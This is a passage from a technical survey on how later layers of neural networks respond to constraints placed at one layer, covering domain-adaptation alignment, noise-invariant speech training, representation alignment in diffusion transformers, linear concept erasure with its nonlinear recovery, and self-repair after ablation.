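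In one set of experiments, the predictor stayed the same while the encoder gained layers. On reviews of different kinds of Amazon products, with a four-layer predictor, target error fell at first and then rose as the encoder deepened. The same happened on two digit-image tasks, one going from handwritten digits (MNIST) to a version with coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M) and the other from photographed house numbers (SVHN) to handwritten digits. The encoder started with two convolutional layers and gained up to six for the first task and up to 24 for the second. With too many layers, target error ended 19.8% above the best case on the first task and 8.8% above it on the second.

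In their 2020 paper, Chuang and colleagues report that encoder depth affected accuracy much less on new source examples than on the target. A developer who tested only on labelled source data would have missed most of the damage.

Adding encoder layers also makes the whole network larger, so a second set of experiments tested placement more cleanly by keeping the total depth fixed and moving the constraint. The best results again came from an intermediate layer. On the digit tasks, the gap between the best and worst placements reached 19.5% with seven convolutional layers in total and 10.4% with 26.

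The number of layers after the constraint mattered much less. With a four-layer encoder on the MNIST-M task, adding as many as seven layers to the predictor lowered target error by only 0.9%. Chuang and colleagues suggest that a good alignment keeps the latent divergence small even for a powerful predictor.

A developer who fine-tunes a model on a new task with a penalty at one layer cannot rely on this. In domain adaptation, the source labels train the later layers on the behaviour the developer wants to carry over, whereas in fine-tuning the new task trains them on something else. The penalty produces no gradient in the layers after it, so it cannot stop them from changing.

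Depth is also a crude measure of what an encoder can do. Widening the encoder's layers changed target error less than adding layers did. When Chuang and colleagues replaced the convolutional encoder with a fully connected one, which has no built-in tendency to treat nearby pixels together, target error on the MNIST-M task was higher than without alignment.

Choosing the layer is difficult because the developer has no target labels to compare the options with. In their 2020 paper, Chuang and colleagues measured how much freedom the constraint leaves at each candidate layer. They searched for networks that satisfied the training objective but disagreed as much as possible with a separately trained reference model on the unlabelled target data. Wide disagreement means that the constraint does not determine the networks' predictions there. They picked the layer with the smallest worst-case disagreement,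 and on their tasks this choice closely tracked the layer with the lowest true target error.

### Penalising several layers at once

A developer can also avoid the choice by constraining many layers. Chuang and colleagues call this multilayer divergence minimisation:

$$\min_h\; R_S(h) + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{L}} \alpha_i\, d\big(p_S^{g_i}, p_T^{g_i}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a set of layers, $d$ is the mismatch between source and target at each layer, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight on the mismatch at layer $i$. The paper gives two reasons to expect this to work. First, the bounds for different layers all hold at once, so making any one of them small is enough. Second, if the source and target already match at layer 2, where the encoder is too simple for complex rearrangements, the deeper layers need to do less matching and have less opportunity to swap the classes.

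The method needed no search for the best layer, yet it did about as well as the best single layer on the Amazon reviews and the SVHN task, and better than any single layer on the MNIST-M task. On photographs of office objects, it matched the best single layer in most cases but did slightly worse in one, where the source pictures came from a digital SLR camera and the target pictures from Amazon. Giving all layers equal weight worked about as well as giving the early ones more.

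These results show that spreading the constraint works, but not that it works by restricting the deeper encoders, because Chuang and colleagues did not measure the terms of the bound with and without the extra penalties.

### Matched pairs and penalties that persist

The class swap is possible because the constraint compares the source and target distributions as wholes, without matching individual examples. If each example has a known counterpart, the penalty can compare the two directly. In *Learning Noise-Invariant Representations for Robust Speech Recognition*, Liang, Huang and Lipton (2018) mixed background noise into speech recordings and trained a network to produce the same activations for the clean and noisy versions of each. They call this method invariant representation learning (IRL).

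Their network has a four-layer encoder, which processes the sound, and a four-layer decoder, which writes the transcript one character at a time. With $\phi_e(x)$ for the encoder's output on the clean recording and $\phi_e(x')$ for its output on the noisy one, the penalty is

$$L_d = \gamma\,\lVert\phi_e(x)-\phi_e(x')\rVert^2 - \lambda\,\frac{\phi_e(x)\cdot\phi_e(x')}{\lVert\phi_e(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi_e(x')\rVert}$$

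The penalty includes a second part, the cosine similarity, because later layers could undo the effect of the first. Suppose the two activations are (10, 0) and (0, 10), which have a squared distance of 200. Dividing both by ten cuts the squared distance to 2, but the next layer can restore the original difference by multiplying by ten. The cosine similarity is zero before and after the division, so shrinking the activations this way does not reduce the second part of the penalty.

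IRL-E applies the penalty only to the encoder's output. If the encoder's two outputs are close but not identical, the decoder can widen the difference between them again. IRL-C (C for cumulative) therefore also applies the penalty to every decoder layer. These extra penalties would be zero if the encoder's outputs matched exactly.

Liang and colleagues trained on LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of read English, and compared these methods with several others. The table gives the percentage of characters each model got wrong. The last two columns show results on the clean test recordings after adding kinds of disturbance that were absent from training.

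| Training method | Clean test set | Harder test set | Reverberation | Overlapping speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.5 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 91.5 |
| Noisy copies, no penalty | 6.4 | 17.5 | 21.0 | 32.0 |
| Discriminator on encoder output | 6.5 | 17.6 | 28.3 | 67.7 |
| Pair penalty on final layer only | 5.1 | 14.8 | 47.6 | 33.0 |
| Pair penalty on encoder output (IRL-E) | 3.5 | 11.2 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
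| Pair penalty on encoder output and all later layers (IRL-C) | 3.3 | 11.0 | 13.8 | 14.1 |

Most of the improvement came from comparing pairs at the encoder's output. The discriminator acted on the same layer but barely helped on the two ordinary test sets, so on those sets what the penalty compared mattered more than the layer it was applied to. The penalty on the final layer did worse than the one on the encoder, although it acts on the activations nearest the output and sends a gradient to every layer. Under reverberation, training with the final-layer penalty gave nearly twice the error of ordinary training.

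Extending the penalty to the later layers improved every score in the table, but by only 0.2 points on the ordinary test sets. Liang and colleagues trained each model five times and kept the best run, so a gain that small may be due to chance. The gain was 4.2 points under reverberation, which fits the idea that the decoder amplifies small mismatches when the disturbance is unfamiliar.

A direct test of that idea would compare the distance between clean and noisy activations at each layer in IRL-E and IRL-C. In *Invariant representation learning for robust deep networks*, Salazar, Liang and colleagues describe the penalties on later layers as a way to make the invariance persist, and they measured this distance at 12 depths of an image classifier. As intended, it was smaller with the cumulative penalty than with noisy copies alone. However, they did not include a model with the penalty on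 only one layer, so the results do not show that a single-layer penalty would have failed.

The benefits were also less consistent outside LibriSpeech. When Salazar and colleagues penalised the last four blocks and the output of an image classifier, its error on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 18.8% to 17.6%. On a smaller collection of speech from the *Wall Street Journal*, adding the penalty to training on clean and noisy copies reduced errors with overlapping speech from 83.5% to 58.3% but raised errors on telephone-quality recordings from 64.7% to 73.0%.

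### When free later layers are an advantage

A developer who wants the later layers to inherit a property has reason to constrain those layers too. In image generation, researchers have constrained one fairly early layer and deliberately left the rest of the network unconstrained.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. A diffusion transformer does this with transformer layers, using one vector for each patch of the image, just as a language model uses one for each token. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the image, and a separate network turns the result back into pixels.

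Such a model has to work out what is in the picture as well as how to draw it. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, proposed to supply the first kind of knowledge from outside. Their method, REPA, takes a vision encoder that other researchers have already trained to recognise images, usually DINOv2, and trains one layer of the diffusion transformer to match it. The loss is

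$$L_{\text{REPA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(y^{[n]},\, p(h_t^{[n]})\big)\right]$$

where $y^{[n]}$ is DINOv2's vector for patch $n$ of the clean image, $h_t^{[n]}$ is the diffusion transformer's vector for that patch of the noisy image, sim measures their similarity, and $p$ is a small network that learns alongside the model. Training adds this loss, with a weight, to the ordinary loss for removing noise.

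The small network $p$ makes the constraint fairly loose. The chosen layer only needs enough information for $p$ to predict DINOv2's vectors, so it doesn't have to copy them and can hold other information.

Yu and colleagues tried the loss at six depths of a 24-layer model. They scored the generated images by FID, which compares their statistics with those of real images and is lower for better images. They also fitted a linear probe to the aligned layer to see how well the probe could identify what was in an image.

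| Aligned layer | FID | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | – |
| 6 | 10.3 | 66.2% |
| 8 | 10.0 | 68.1% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 68.6% |
| 12 | 11.2 | 69.4% |
| 14 | 11.6 | 70.0% |
| 16 | 12.1 | 71.1% |

Alignment at any of these depths helped a great deal. Past layer 8, however, image quality fell as probe accuracy rose, so a developer who chose the layer by probe accuracy would have picked layer 16, which gave the worst images of the six. The scores at layers 6, 8 and 10 are within 0.5 of each other, so the results favour the first half of the network more clearly than they favour layer 8 in particular.

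Yu and colleagues chose layer 8 for their later experiments. With alignment at that layer, a larger, 28-layer model reached a better FID after 400,000 training steps (7.9) than the same model did without alignment after seven million (8.3).

One hypothesis is that constraining only the early layers leaves the later ones free to model fine detail, such as edges and textures, once the early layers have identified what the picture contains. This fits the observation that in a 28-layer model trained without alignment, probe accuracy peaks at layer 20 and then falls quickly, possibly because the last layers represent something other than content.

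The depth comparison cannot confirm the explanation, because moving the loss from layer 8 to layer 16 reduces the number of free layers from 16 to eight and also makes the loss affect the weights of layers 9 to 16. The images may get worse because too few free layers remain, or because the loss now pushes twice as many layers towards features that suit recognition. Keeping the loss at layer 8 and varying the number of layers after it would help separate these two explanations.

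### An alignment that stops helping

A constraint that helps early in training can do harm later. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* that switching the REPA loss off after 400,000 steps gave better images than keeping it on, while switching it off after 100,000 steps gave worse ones.

To look for the cause, they measured the cosine of the angle between the two losses' gradients for the weights of layer 8 in a 28-layer model. The cosine is positive when the losses push the weights in similar directions and negative when they oppose each other. For images with 10% noise mixed in, it was 0.07 after 100,000 steps, –0.01 after 300,000, 0.04 after 600,000 and –0.49 after four million.

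Wang and colleagues describe three stages, in which the losses first agree, then become unrelated, then conflict. The conflict is clear at four million steps. The earlier stages are less clear, because even the highest of these values corresponds to nearly a right angle, and between 300,000 and 600,000 steps the sign changes back and forth.

The alignment loss is measured at layer 8, so it only affects the gradients of the weights up to that layer. This conflict is therefore limited to those weights, and leaving the later layers free does not remove it.

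The remedy, HASTE, stops the alignment partway through training and adds a second loss that trains some layers to copy DINOv2's attention patterns. In the 28-layer model, keeping both losses on for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) gave an FID of 8.1, while switching both off after 50 epochs gave 5.3 (lower is better).

That comparison reverses after 80 epochs, when the model that still had both losses scored 5.5 and the model that had dropped them scored 7.3. Wang and colleagues also report that training became unstable after about 50 epochs, so a single checkpoint may be a poor guide. Results from smaller models support dropping the losses early more consistently, with FID improving from 21.3 to 19.6 in a 12-layer model and from 8.9 to 7.9 in a 24-layer one.

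Wang and colleagues conjecture that the losses come to conflict because of a mismatch in capacity, since DINOv2 learned to recognise images and discards fine detail that the diffusion model eventually needs. They tested part of this by giving DINOv2 blurred images. Blurring barely changed the early benefit of alignment, so that benefit must come mainly from the images' coarse content. The test does not show that missing detail causes the later conflict.

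They also argue that the last layers should stay free because they turn a general plan into exact corrections to the image. In the 24-layer model, applying the attention loss to layers 5 to 8 gave an FID of 7.9, better than the 8.3 for layers 3 to 8 and the 8.9 for layers 7 and 8 alone. This supports leaving the first few layers free. None of the three ranges went past layer 8, so the argument about the last layers remains untested.

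### Other depths, and two layers at once

Later work has not settled on layer 8 or on a fixed fraction of the depth. *Semantics Lead the Way* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) aligned layer 2. Its model receives a compressed, noisy version of DINOv2's features as part of its input, so the aligned layer only has to clean up information that is already there. This may be why such an early layer is enough. *PixelU* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) aligned the middle layer in each of three models, with 12, 24 and 36 layers. Alignment improved the smallest model's FID from 30.9 to 26.9. These models generate pixels directly and process the image at reduced resolution in their middle layers, which makes those layers a natural place for information about content.

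*RouteREPA* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared alignment depths in another model that works on pixels, which has 12 layers. Without alignment, its FID was 32.2. Aligning layer 4 lowered it to 27.5, and aligning layer 6 lowered it to 26.7. Aligning both layers gave 27.0, no better than aligning layer 6 alone.

That result is weaker evidence against constraining several layers than it seems. In the two-layer version, Tan and colleagues added the vectors from layers 4 and 6 and compared the sum with DINOv2, so the loss does not require either layer to match on its own. Multilayer divergence minimisation and IRL-C, by contrast, penalise each layer separately.

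Tan and colleagues think the two goals compete for space in the same vectors. They trained small networks to rebuild the image from a finished model's activations, and this was harder when the model had been aligned. Alignment did no comparable damage in a matching model that worked on compressed images. These tests measured a loss of detail in the pixel model, but alignment still improved its final images.

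Their method, RouteREPA, divides each constrained layer between the two goals. A small network, the router, reads the average activation $\bar h$ over all patches and computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each coordinate:

$$g = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W\bar h + b), \qquad h^{\text{gen}} = g\odot h, \qquad h^{\text{align}} = (1-g)\odot h$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The next layer receives $h^{\text{gen}}$, and the alignment loss applies to $h^{\text{align}}$. If the weight for a coordinate is 0.9, the later layers receive 90% of its value and the alignment loss applies to the other 10%.

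With routers, aligning layer 4 gave an FID of 24.2, layer 6 gave 23.4, and both gave 22.2, so aligning a second layer now helped. Tan and colleagues checked whether some of the gain came from the extra weights. At layer 4, a router on the generating side alone gave 27.3, hardly better than plain alignment, and two independent routers gave 26.7. Most of the gain appeared only when a larger share for one goal meant a smaller share for the other.

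The routers also changed during training, at first giving relatively more weight to alignment on very noisy images and later moving steadily towards generation. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding, from a different model and a different kind of measurement, that alignment is most useful early on.

Competition between content and pixel detail is probably only part of the explanation. Routers also improved a 12-layer model that works on compressed images, lowering its FID from 24.4 with plain alignment to 21.9, even though Tan and colleagues had found that alignment caused no loss of detail in their own compressed-image model.

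## Erased information that reappears in later layers

Whether later layers with fixed weights can recover an erased property depends on what linear erasure leaves in the activations.

### The condition for linear erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a property $s$ if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of $s$:

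$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid s=i] = \mathbb{E}[h] \quad\text{for every } i$$

If $s$ is whether a text is in French or English, the average activation over the French texts has to equal the average over the English ones.

Equal averages are enough to prevent any linear classifier from separating the languages. The classifier's average score over the French texts equals its score for the average French activation, and the same holds for English. Under a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the average loss over a set of scores is at least the loss at their average. The classifier therefore does no better than it would if every text's activation equaled the average for its language. When the two averages are equal, every text would then get the same score, so the classifier does no better than a constant one. But if they differ, tilting a constant classifier slightly along the difference lowers the cross-entropy.

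The guarantee holds for the texts used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that on new texts, estimation error can leave a linear trace that a probe detects.

### A bit that a linear probe misses

Suppose a layer stores a bit $s$ as two numbers, $a = r$ and $b = r \text{ XOR } s$, where $r$ is a fair coin flip. XOR gives 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match. Whether $s$ is 0 or 1, each number is 1 half the time, so the average activation is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, which satisfies the condition for linear erasure.

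The next layer can restore $s$ with two ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output 0 for negative ones:

| $s$ | $r$ | Stored pair $(a,b)$ | ReLU$(a-b)$ | ReLU$(b-a)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is the absolute difference $|a-b|$, which always equals $s$. A linear probe on these two units is right every time.

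The theorem covers loss but not accuracy. If $s$ is also a fair coin, the linear rule "guess 0 only when $a+b$ exceeds 1.5" gets three of the four cases right. But a linear probe trained with cross-entropy settles on a probability of 0.5 for every input, so an engineer who checks the erasure with such a probe, as is usual, finds no trace of $s$.

This recovery may seem to conflict with the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. If $z$ is the set of activations at the edited layer and $f$ is the computation after it, then

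$$I(f(z);\,s) \le I(z;\,s)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that a reader with unlimited computing power could learn about $s$. Later layers cannot create information that $z$ lacks. In the XOR example, however, the pair $(a,b)$ already holds the full bit, so restoring it breaks no rule.

The information a linear reader can use rises from zero bits to one. Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They illustrate it with an intercepted message in code, which contains the enemy's plans but is no help until somebody decrypts it. Computation can increase usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for it.

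The inequality also applies only to $z$ as a whole, because the vector at a single token can still gain information about $s$ through a bypass route.

Even erasing a property from the last layer may not stop it from affecting the output. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, place four clusters of activations in the four quadrants of a plane, with diagonally opposite clusters sharing the same value of $s$. A linear probe for $s$ fails, but a classifier with one class per quadrant reveals $s$ through the class it picks. They prove that this cannot happen with only two classes, for a simplified type of classifier. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so its choice could depend on a property that no linear probe finds in the last layer.

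### Amnesic probing

These examples show that later layers can recover erased information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in a trained language model by editing BERT-base, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. BERT predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. In the masked condition, a blank marker replaces the word to be predicted. In the visible condition, the word stays in the input.

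The experiments used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which erases a property by repeated probing and projection. The process stopped when a new probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common answer. Erasing part of speech, which had 12 tags such as noun and verb, required removing 264 directions at the last layer when the word was visible.

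Removing the directions that INLP identified for the tags cut the accuracy of BERT's word predictions from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 89.7%. BERT evidently uses something that INLP removes along with the tags. Erasing information about where phrases begin left word prediction accuracy at about 94%, although a probe could find phrase beginnings with 85% accuracy.

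To test for recovery, Elazar and colleagues erased the tags at one layer, ran BERT's remaining layers, and trained a new probe at each of them. When the word was visible, erasing at any of the first seven layers left later probes only 5.72 to 12.69 points below their normal accuracy. Erasing in the upper part of the network lowered their accuracy by 16.57 to 46.39 points.

When the word was masked, the pattern reversed, and tags erased at low layers were harder to recover than tags erased at high layers. After erasure at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common tag.

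Elazar and colleagues do not explain the reversal. When the word is visible, its identity largely determines its tag. For example, "the" is a determiner wherever it appears. An early edit can remove the tag but leave enough information about the word's identity for later layers to recompute the tag. An edit near the top leaves few layers to do this.

In the masked condition, the vector at the blank starts with no information about the missing word, and attention adds information from neighbouring positions. Near the top of the network, the vector may already encode a few likely candidates for the word. If those candidates share a tag, later layers can derive the tag from them even after an edit has erased it.

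The failure to recover after an edit at layer 2 is harder to explain. Attention in the ten remaining layers could still bring in clues from other positions, including the markers at the start and end of the text, which Elazar and colleagues left unedited. Perhaps the edit damaged more than the tags. INLP removed 240 directions at the last layer in the masked condition, and a comparable loss at layer 2 could keep attention from bringing clues into the blank's vector.

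### Where erasure hurts the prediction

Elazar and colleagues also measured how erasing the tags at each layer changed BERT's final word predictions, compared with removing random directions at the same layer. When the word was visible, erasure reduced accuracy most at layer 11, by 41 points, but improved the predictions at some other layers. When the word was masked, erasure hurt the predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes recovered the tags best from the last layers.

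The damage from an edit at a given layer depends on both how much the model needs the property and how easily the remaining layers can restore it. This complicates the interpretation of such results, which are often read as a map of where the model uses a property. If later layers restore the tag in time, the prediction survives however much the model depends on the tag. An edit at layer 11 leaves only one layer to restore it.

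The layer at which erasure does the most damage also depends on the eraser. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the visible-word experiment, INLP did the most damage at layer 6. Their own eraser had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11.

### Why INLP removes too much

A vector with two numbers shows how the erasers differ. Let $c$ be the concept to erase, +1 or –1 with equal probability, and let $n$ be unrelated information with mean 0. The layer stores

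$$h = (n + c,\; n)$$

The best linear probe subtracts the second number from the first, which gives exactly $c$. Projecting out that probe's direction turns the activation into $(n + c/2,\; n + c/2)$. Both numbers now contain $c/2$, so a second probe can still partly predict the concept. Projecting out the second probe's direction leaves $(0, 0)$, so two rounds of INLP erase $n$ as well as the concept.

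In a real model with hundreds of dimensions, INLP can also fail to fully erase the concept. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied 32 rounds of INLP to a signal for whether a language model's answer is correct. Afterward, a probe on Qwen2-7B still scored 0.75, down from 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Belrose and colleagues derived least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which equalises the class averages with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance. In the example, LEACE subtracts $c$ and leaves $n$ alone, returning $(n, n)$. An activation of (4, 3) becomes (3, 3), whereas deleting the coordinate that correlates with the concept would give (0, 3).

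The general formula is

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mu)$$

and works in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation $\mu$, then multiply by the matrix $W$, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated.
2. Apply the projection $P$, which keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept.
3. Undo the rescaling with $W^{+}$, the (pseudo)inverse of $W$.
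4. Subtract the result from the original activation.

For 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removes 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a probe could still beat the commonest-tag guess.

### Scrubbing every layer

LEACE does little other damage, so an engineer can apply it at every layer, a procedure Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. If one layer restores the concept in a form that a linear probe can detect, the next application of LEACE removes it again.

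The erasers have to be fitted in layer order. Suppose layer 2 of the unedited model copies the tag from layer 1 along direction $u$. Once an eraser has removed the tag at layer 1, layer 2 may use a nonlinear trace of the tag to rebuild it along a different direction $v$. An eraser fitted to the unedited model would remove $u$ and leave $v$. Concept scrubbing therefore fits an eraser to the activations entering the first layer, applies it, passes the edited activations through that layer, and fits the next eraser to the output, repeating this up to the last layer.

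Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech tags from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. The table gives the loss, in bits per byte of text, for four of the seven models. Lower loss is better. SAL is an earlier eraser that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates. In the two-number example, it returns $(0, n)$. The last column gives the loss from guessing each token by its overall frequency, ignoring the context.

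| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

With LEACE, LLaMA 7B's perplexity per byte (2 raised to the loss) roughly doubles, from 1.6 to 3.3. Random erasure at every layer barely changes it, so the models depend on whatever LEACE removes.

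Some of the loss probably comes from feeding later layers activations unlike any in their training, so it is less certain how much comes from the missing tags. The scrubbed Pythia 12B predicts text worse than a table of token frequencies would, but a model that had lost only its knowledge of grammar should be able to match that table.

A layer can still use the concept internally after scrubbing. If the scrubbed input contains the XOR pair, the layer's feed-forward part can compute $s$ and use it before the next eraser is applied.

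### Amnesic probing with cleaner erasers

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiments with INLP, LEACE and mean projection, which projects out the difference between each class's average representation and the average of the rest. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each method removed the 12 part-of-speech tags. The figures in brackets give its accuracy after the same number of random directions were removed instead.

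| Eraser | Directions removed | Word visible | Word masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.1% | 57.0% |
| INLP | 240 | 73.0% (90.2%) | 33.3% (54.3%) |
| Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% (94.1%) | 48.6% (56.9%) |
| LEACE | 12 | 90.2% (94.0%) | 50.4% (56.7%) |

Cleaner erasers still lower BERT's accuracy more than random edits do, but the effect is much smaller than with INLP. When the word is visible, accuracy drops by about 4 points with LEACE and 21 with INLP. For a finer set of 45 tags, the INLP result was uninformative, because accuracy fell to 14.6% when INLP removed the tags but to 4.9% when random directions were removed instead.

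Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the test of recovery at later layers, so the original recovery figures still depend on INLP. Part of the 16 to 46 points that later probes lost may be due to damage INLP did to other information. The good recovery after early edits to visible words is a more reliable result, because such damage would make recovery look worse.

### Recovery within one or two layers

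Two experiments from November 2026 tested recovery after LEACE, in models that process images.

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied AION-1, a 12-layer transformer that reads images and brightness measurements of galaxies. They kept its weights frozen and erased the galaxy's apparent spread, meaning how much of its light falls outside a small central disc, from the output of the first layer. At that layer, the $R^2$ of a probe for the spread, which is the share of the variation that the probe explains, fell from 0.903 to zero. After the attention part of the next layer, it recovered to 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

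The spread was almost as readable as before the erasure, but it had lost some of its usefulness for predicting redshift, a measure of a galaxy's distance that astronomers use AION-1 to estimate. A redshift probe at the end of the network scored 0.865 after the erasure, compared with 0.918 normally and 0.908 after a control edit that removed an unrelated direction.

This recovery may have a simpler explanation than an XOR code. Zhang and colleagues fitted their eraser to the average over all 585 tokens of a galaxy, so individual tokens could still hold the property linearly. Suppose one token holds $n + s$ and another holds $n - s$, where $s$ represents the property. Their average is $n$, because $s$ cancels. Attention that weights the first token at 0.75 and the second at 0.25 produces $n + 0.5s$, which contains the property again.

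In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found a nonlinear code in a network that was still training. They trained the vision encoder DINOv2 to tell land birds from water birds on pictures where every land bird had a land background and every water bird had a water background. They applied LEACE at layer 9 to stop the model from using the background, and kept all the weights trainable.

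After training, a newly fitted linear probe for the background scored 0.59 at layer 9, where 0.5 is chance, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers. The average activations for land and water were equal, as LEACE requires, but the coordinates varied together in different ways for the two backgrounds. The XOR pair has the same structure, since $a$ and $b$ rise and fall together when $s = 0$ and move in opposite directions when $s = 1$.

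Belrose and colleagues asked in 2023 whether training would get around linear erasure by encoding a concept nonlinearly. Fel and colleagues report that it can. Their analysis indicates that ReLU layers carry some of this nonlinear encoding anyway, and that training strengthens it when the eraser is repeatedly refitted.

When Fel and colleagues applied the same eraser at the last layer instead of layer 9, the nonlinear probe failed along with the linear one. They take this to mean that the background information was gone, since the probe was more powerful than the small network that turned the last layer into a decision. With the eraser at layer 9, however, the encoder can benefit from keeping the background in nonlinear form, because the layers above can decode it.

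### Erasing nonlinear traces as well

If erasure removed all information about a property from every position at one layer, no later layer could recover it from that layer's activations, by the data-processing inequality. In practice, an engineer can only check that particular kinds of probe fail to find the property. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable method can prevent every nonlinear function from recovering the property without destroying other information, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the property in encrypted form.

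Newer erasers make recovery harder, but it is still unclear whether they prevent it. The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed gender from representations of short biographies. Three kinds of nonlinear probe then guessed gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. The probes could still identify the person's profession about three times in four. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) removed the unwanted attribute gradually and tracked how much useful information was lost with it. The loss was smaller in representations from more capable models, which keep the attribute more separate from other information.

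## Later layers that undo a steering intervention

Self-repair occurs when later layers offset part of an edit. Researchers first measured it using ablation, which replaces the output of one part of a trained model with zeros or with that part's output on an unrelated prompt.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the attention and MLP parts of a 32-layer language model one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each part's effect on the score of the model's top-ranked token in two ways. The direct effect is what the part's output adds to that score through the output matrix. The total effect is how much the score changes when they ablate the part and let every later layer respond.

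McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the top token's score by less than the layer's direct effect alone, even though ablation also removes input that later layers use. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 increased its contribution to the same token. Late MLPs, which often lower the top token's score, also lowered it less than before.

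These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. If the ablated layer had been adding 10 points, the score would fall by only about 3. At layer 23, the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the response, which measures how predictable the compensation was rather than how complete.

Compensation did not increase with the number of layers remaining after the ablated one. Ablating early layers changed the output a great deal, although those layers had almost no direct effect for later layers to replace. Ablating the last layers left too few layers after them to compensate.

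McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers of one model on one kind of prompt. They could not say what the compensating layers respond to, or why a model would learn to withstand damage that never occurs in use. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could not be the reason, because this model was trained without it.

### Opposition that exists before the edit

A later layer that follows a fixed rule can look like a backup that switches on to compensate when an earlier layer is ablated. Suppose that one layer adds 10 points to a token's score, and a later MLP always subtracts 0.7 times whatever that layer added. In the intact model, the pair contributes 10 – 7 = 3 points. Ablating the first layer reduces both contributions to zero. The score drops by only 3 points although the first layer's direct effect was 10, so the MLP seems to have restored 7 points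 while following the same rule.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair works this way. They asked four language models to judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of its preference for the right answer. They then varied the activity of these neurons by a dose $\lambda$ instead of deleting them. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, –1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between.

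A backup that switches on would stay flat until the signal had weakened enough, then rise. A fixed response gives a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is what a later component $r$ contributes to the right answer, $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the edited neurons, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component counteracts the signal more strongly as the signal grows.

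Of 81 later components, 68 had a response whose slope against dose was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two others, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Those two doses lay between the fitted ones, so the test might not distinguish a line from a gentle curve, and the response levelled off at doses beyond –1. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so negative slopes may be less common among other components.

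Even in an unedited model, a layer often partly cancels what the previous layer added. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about –0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second removes about a fifth of the first. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and developed during pretraining.

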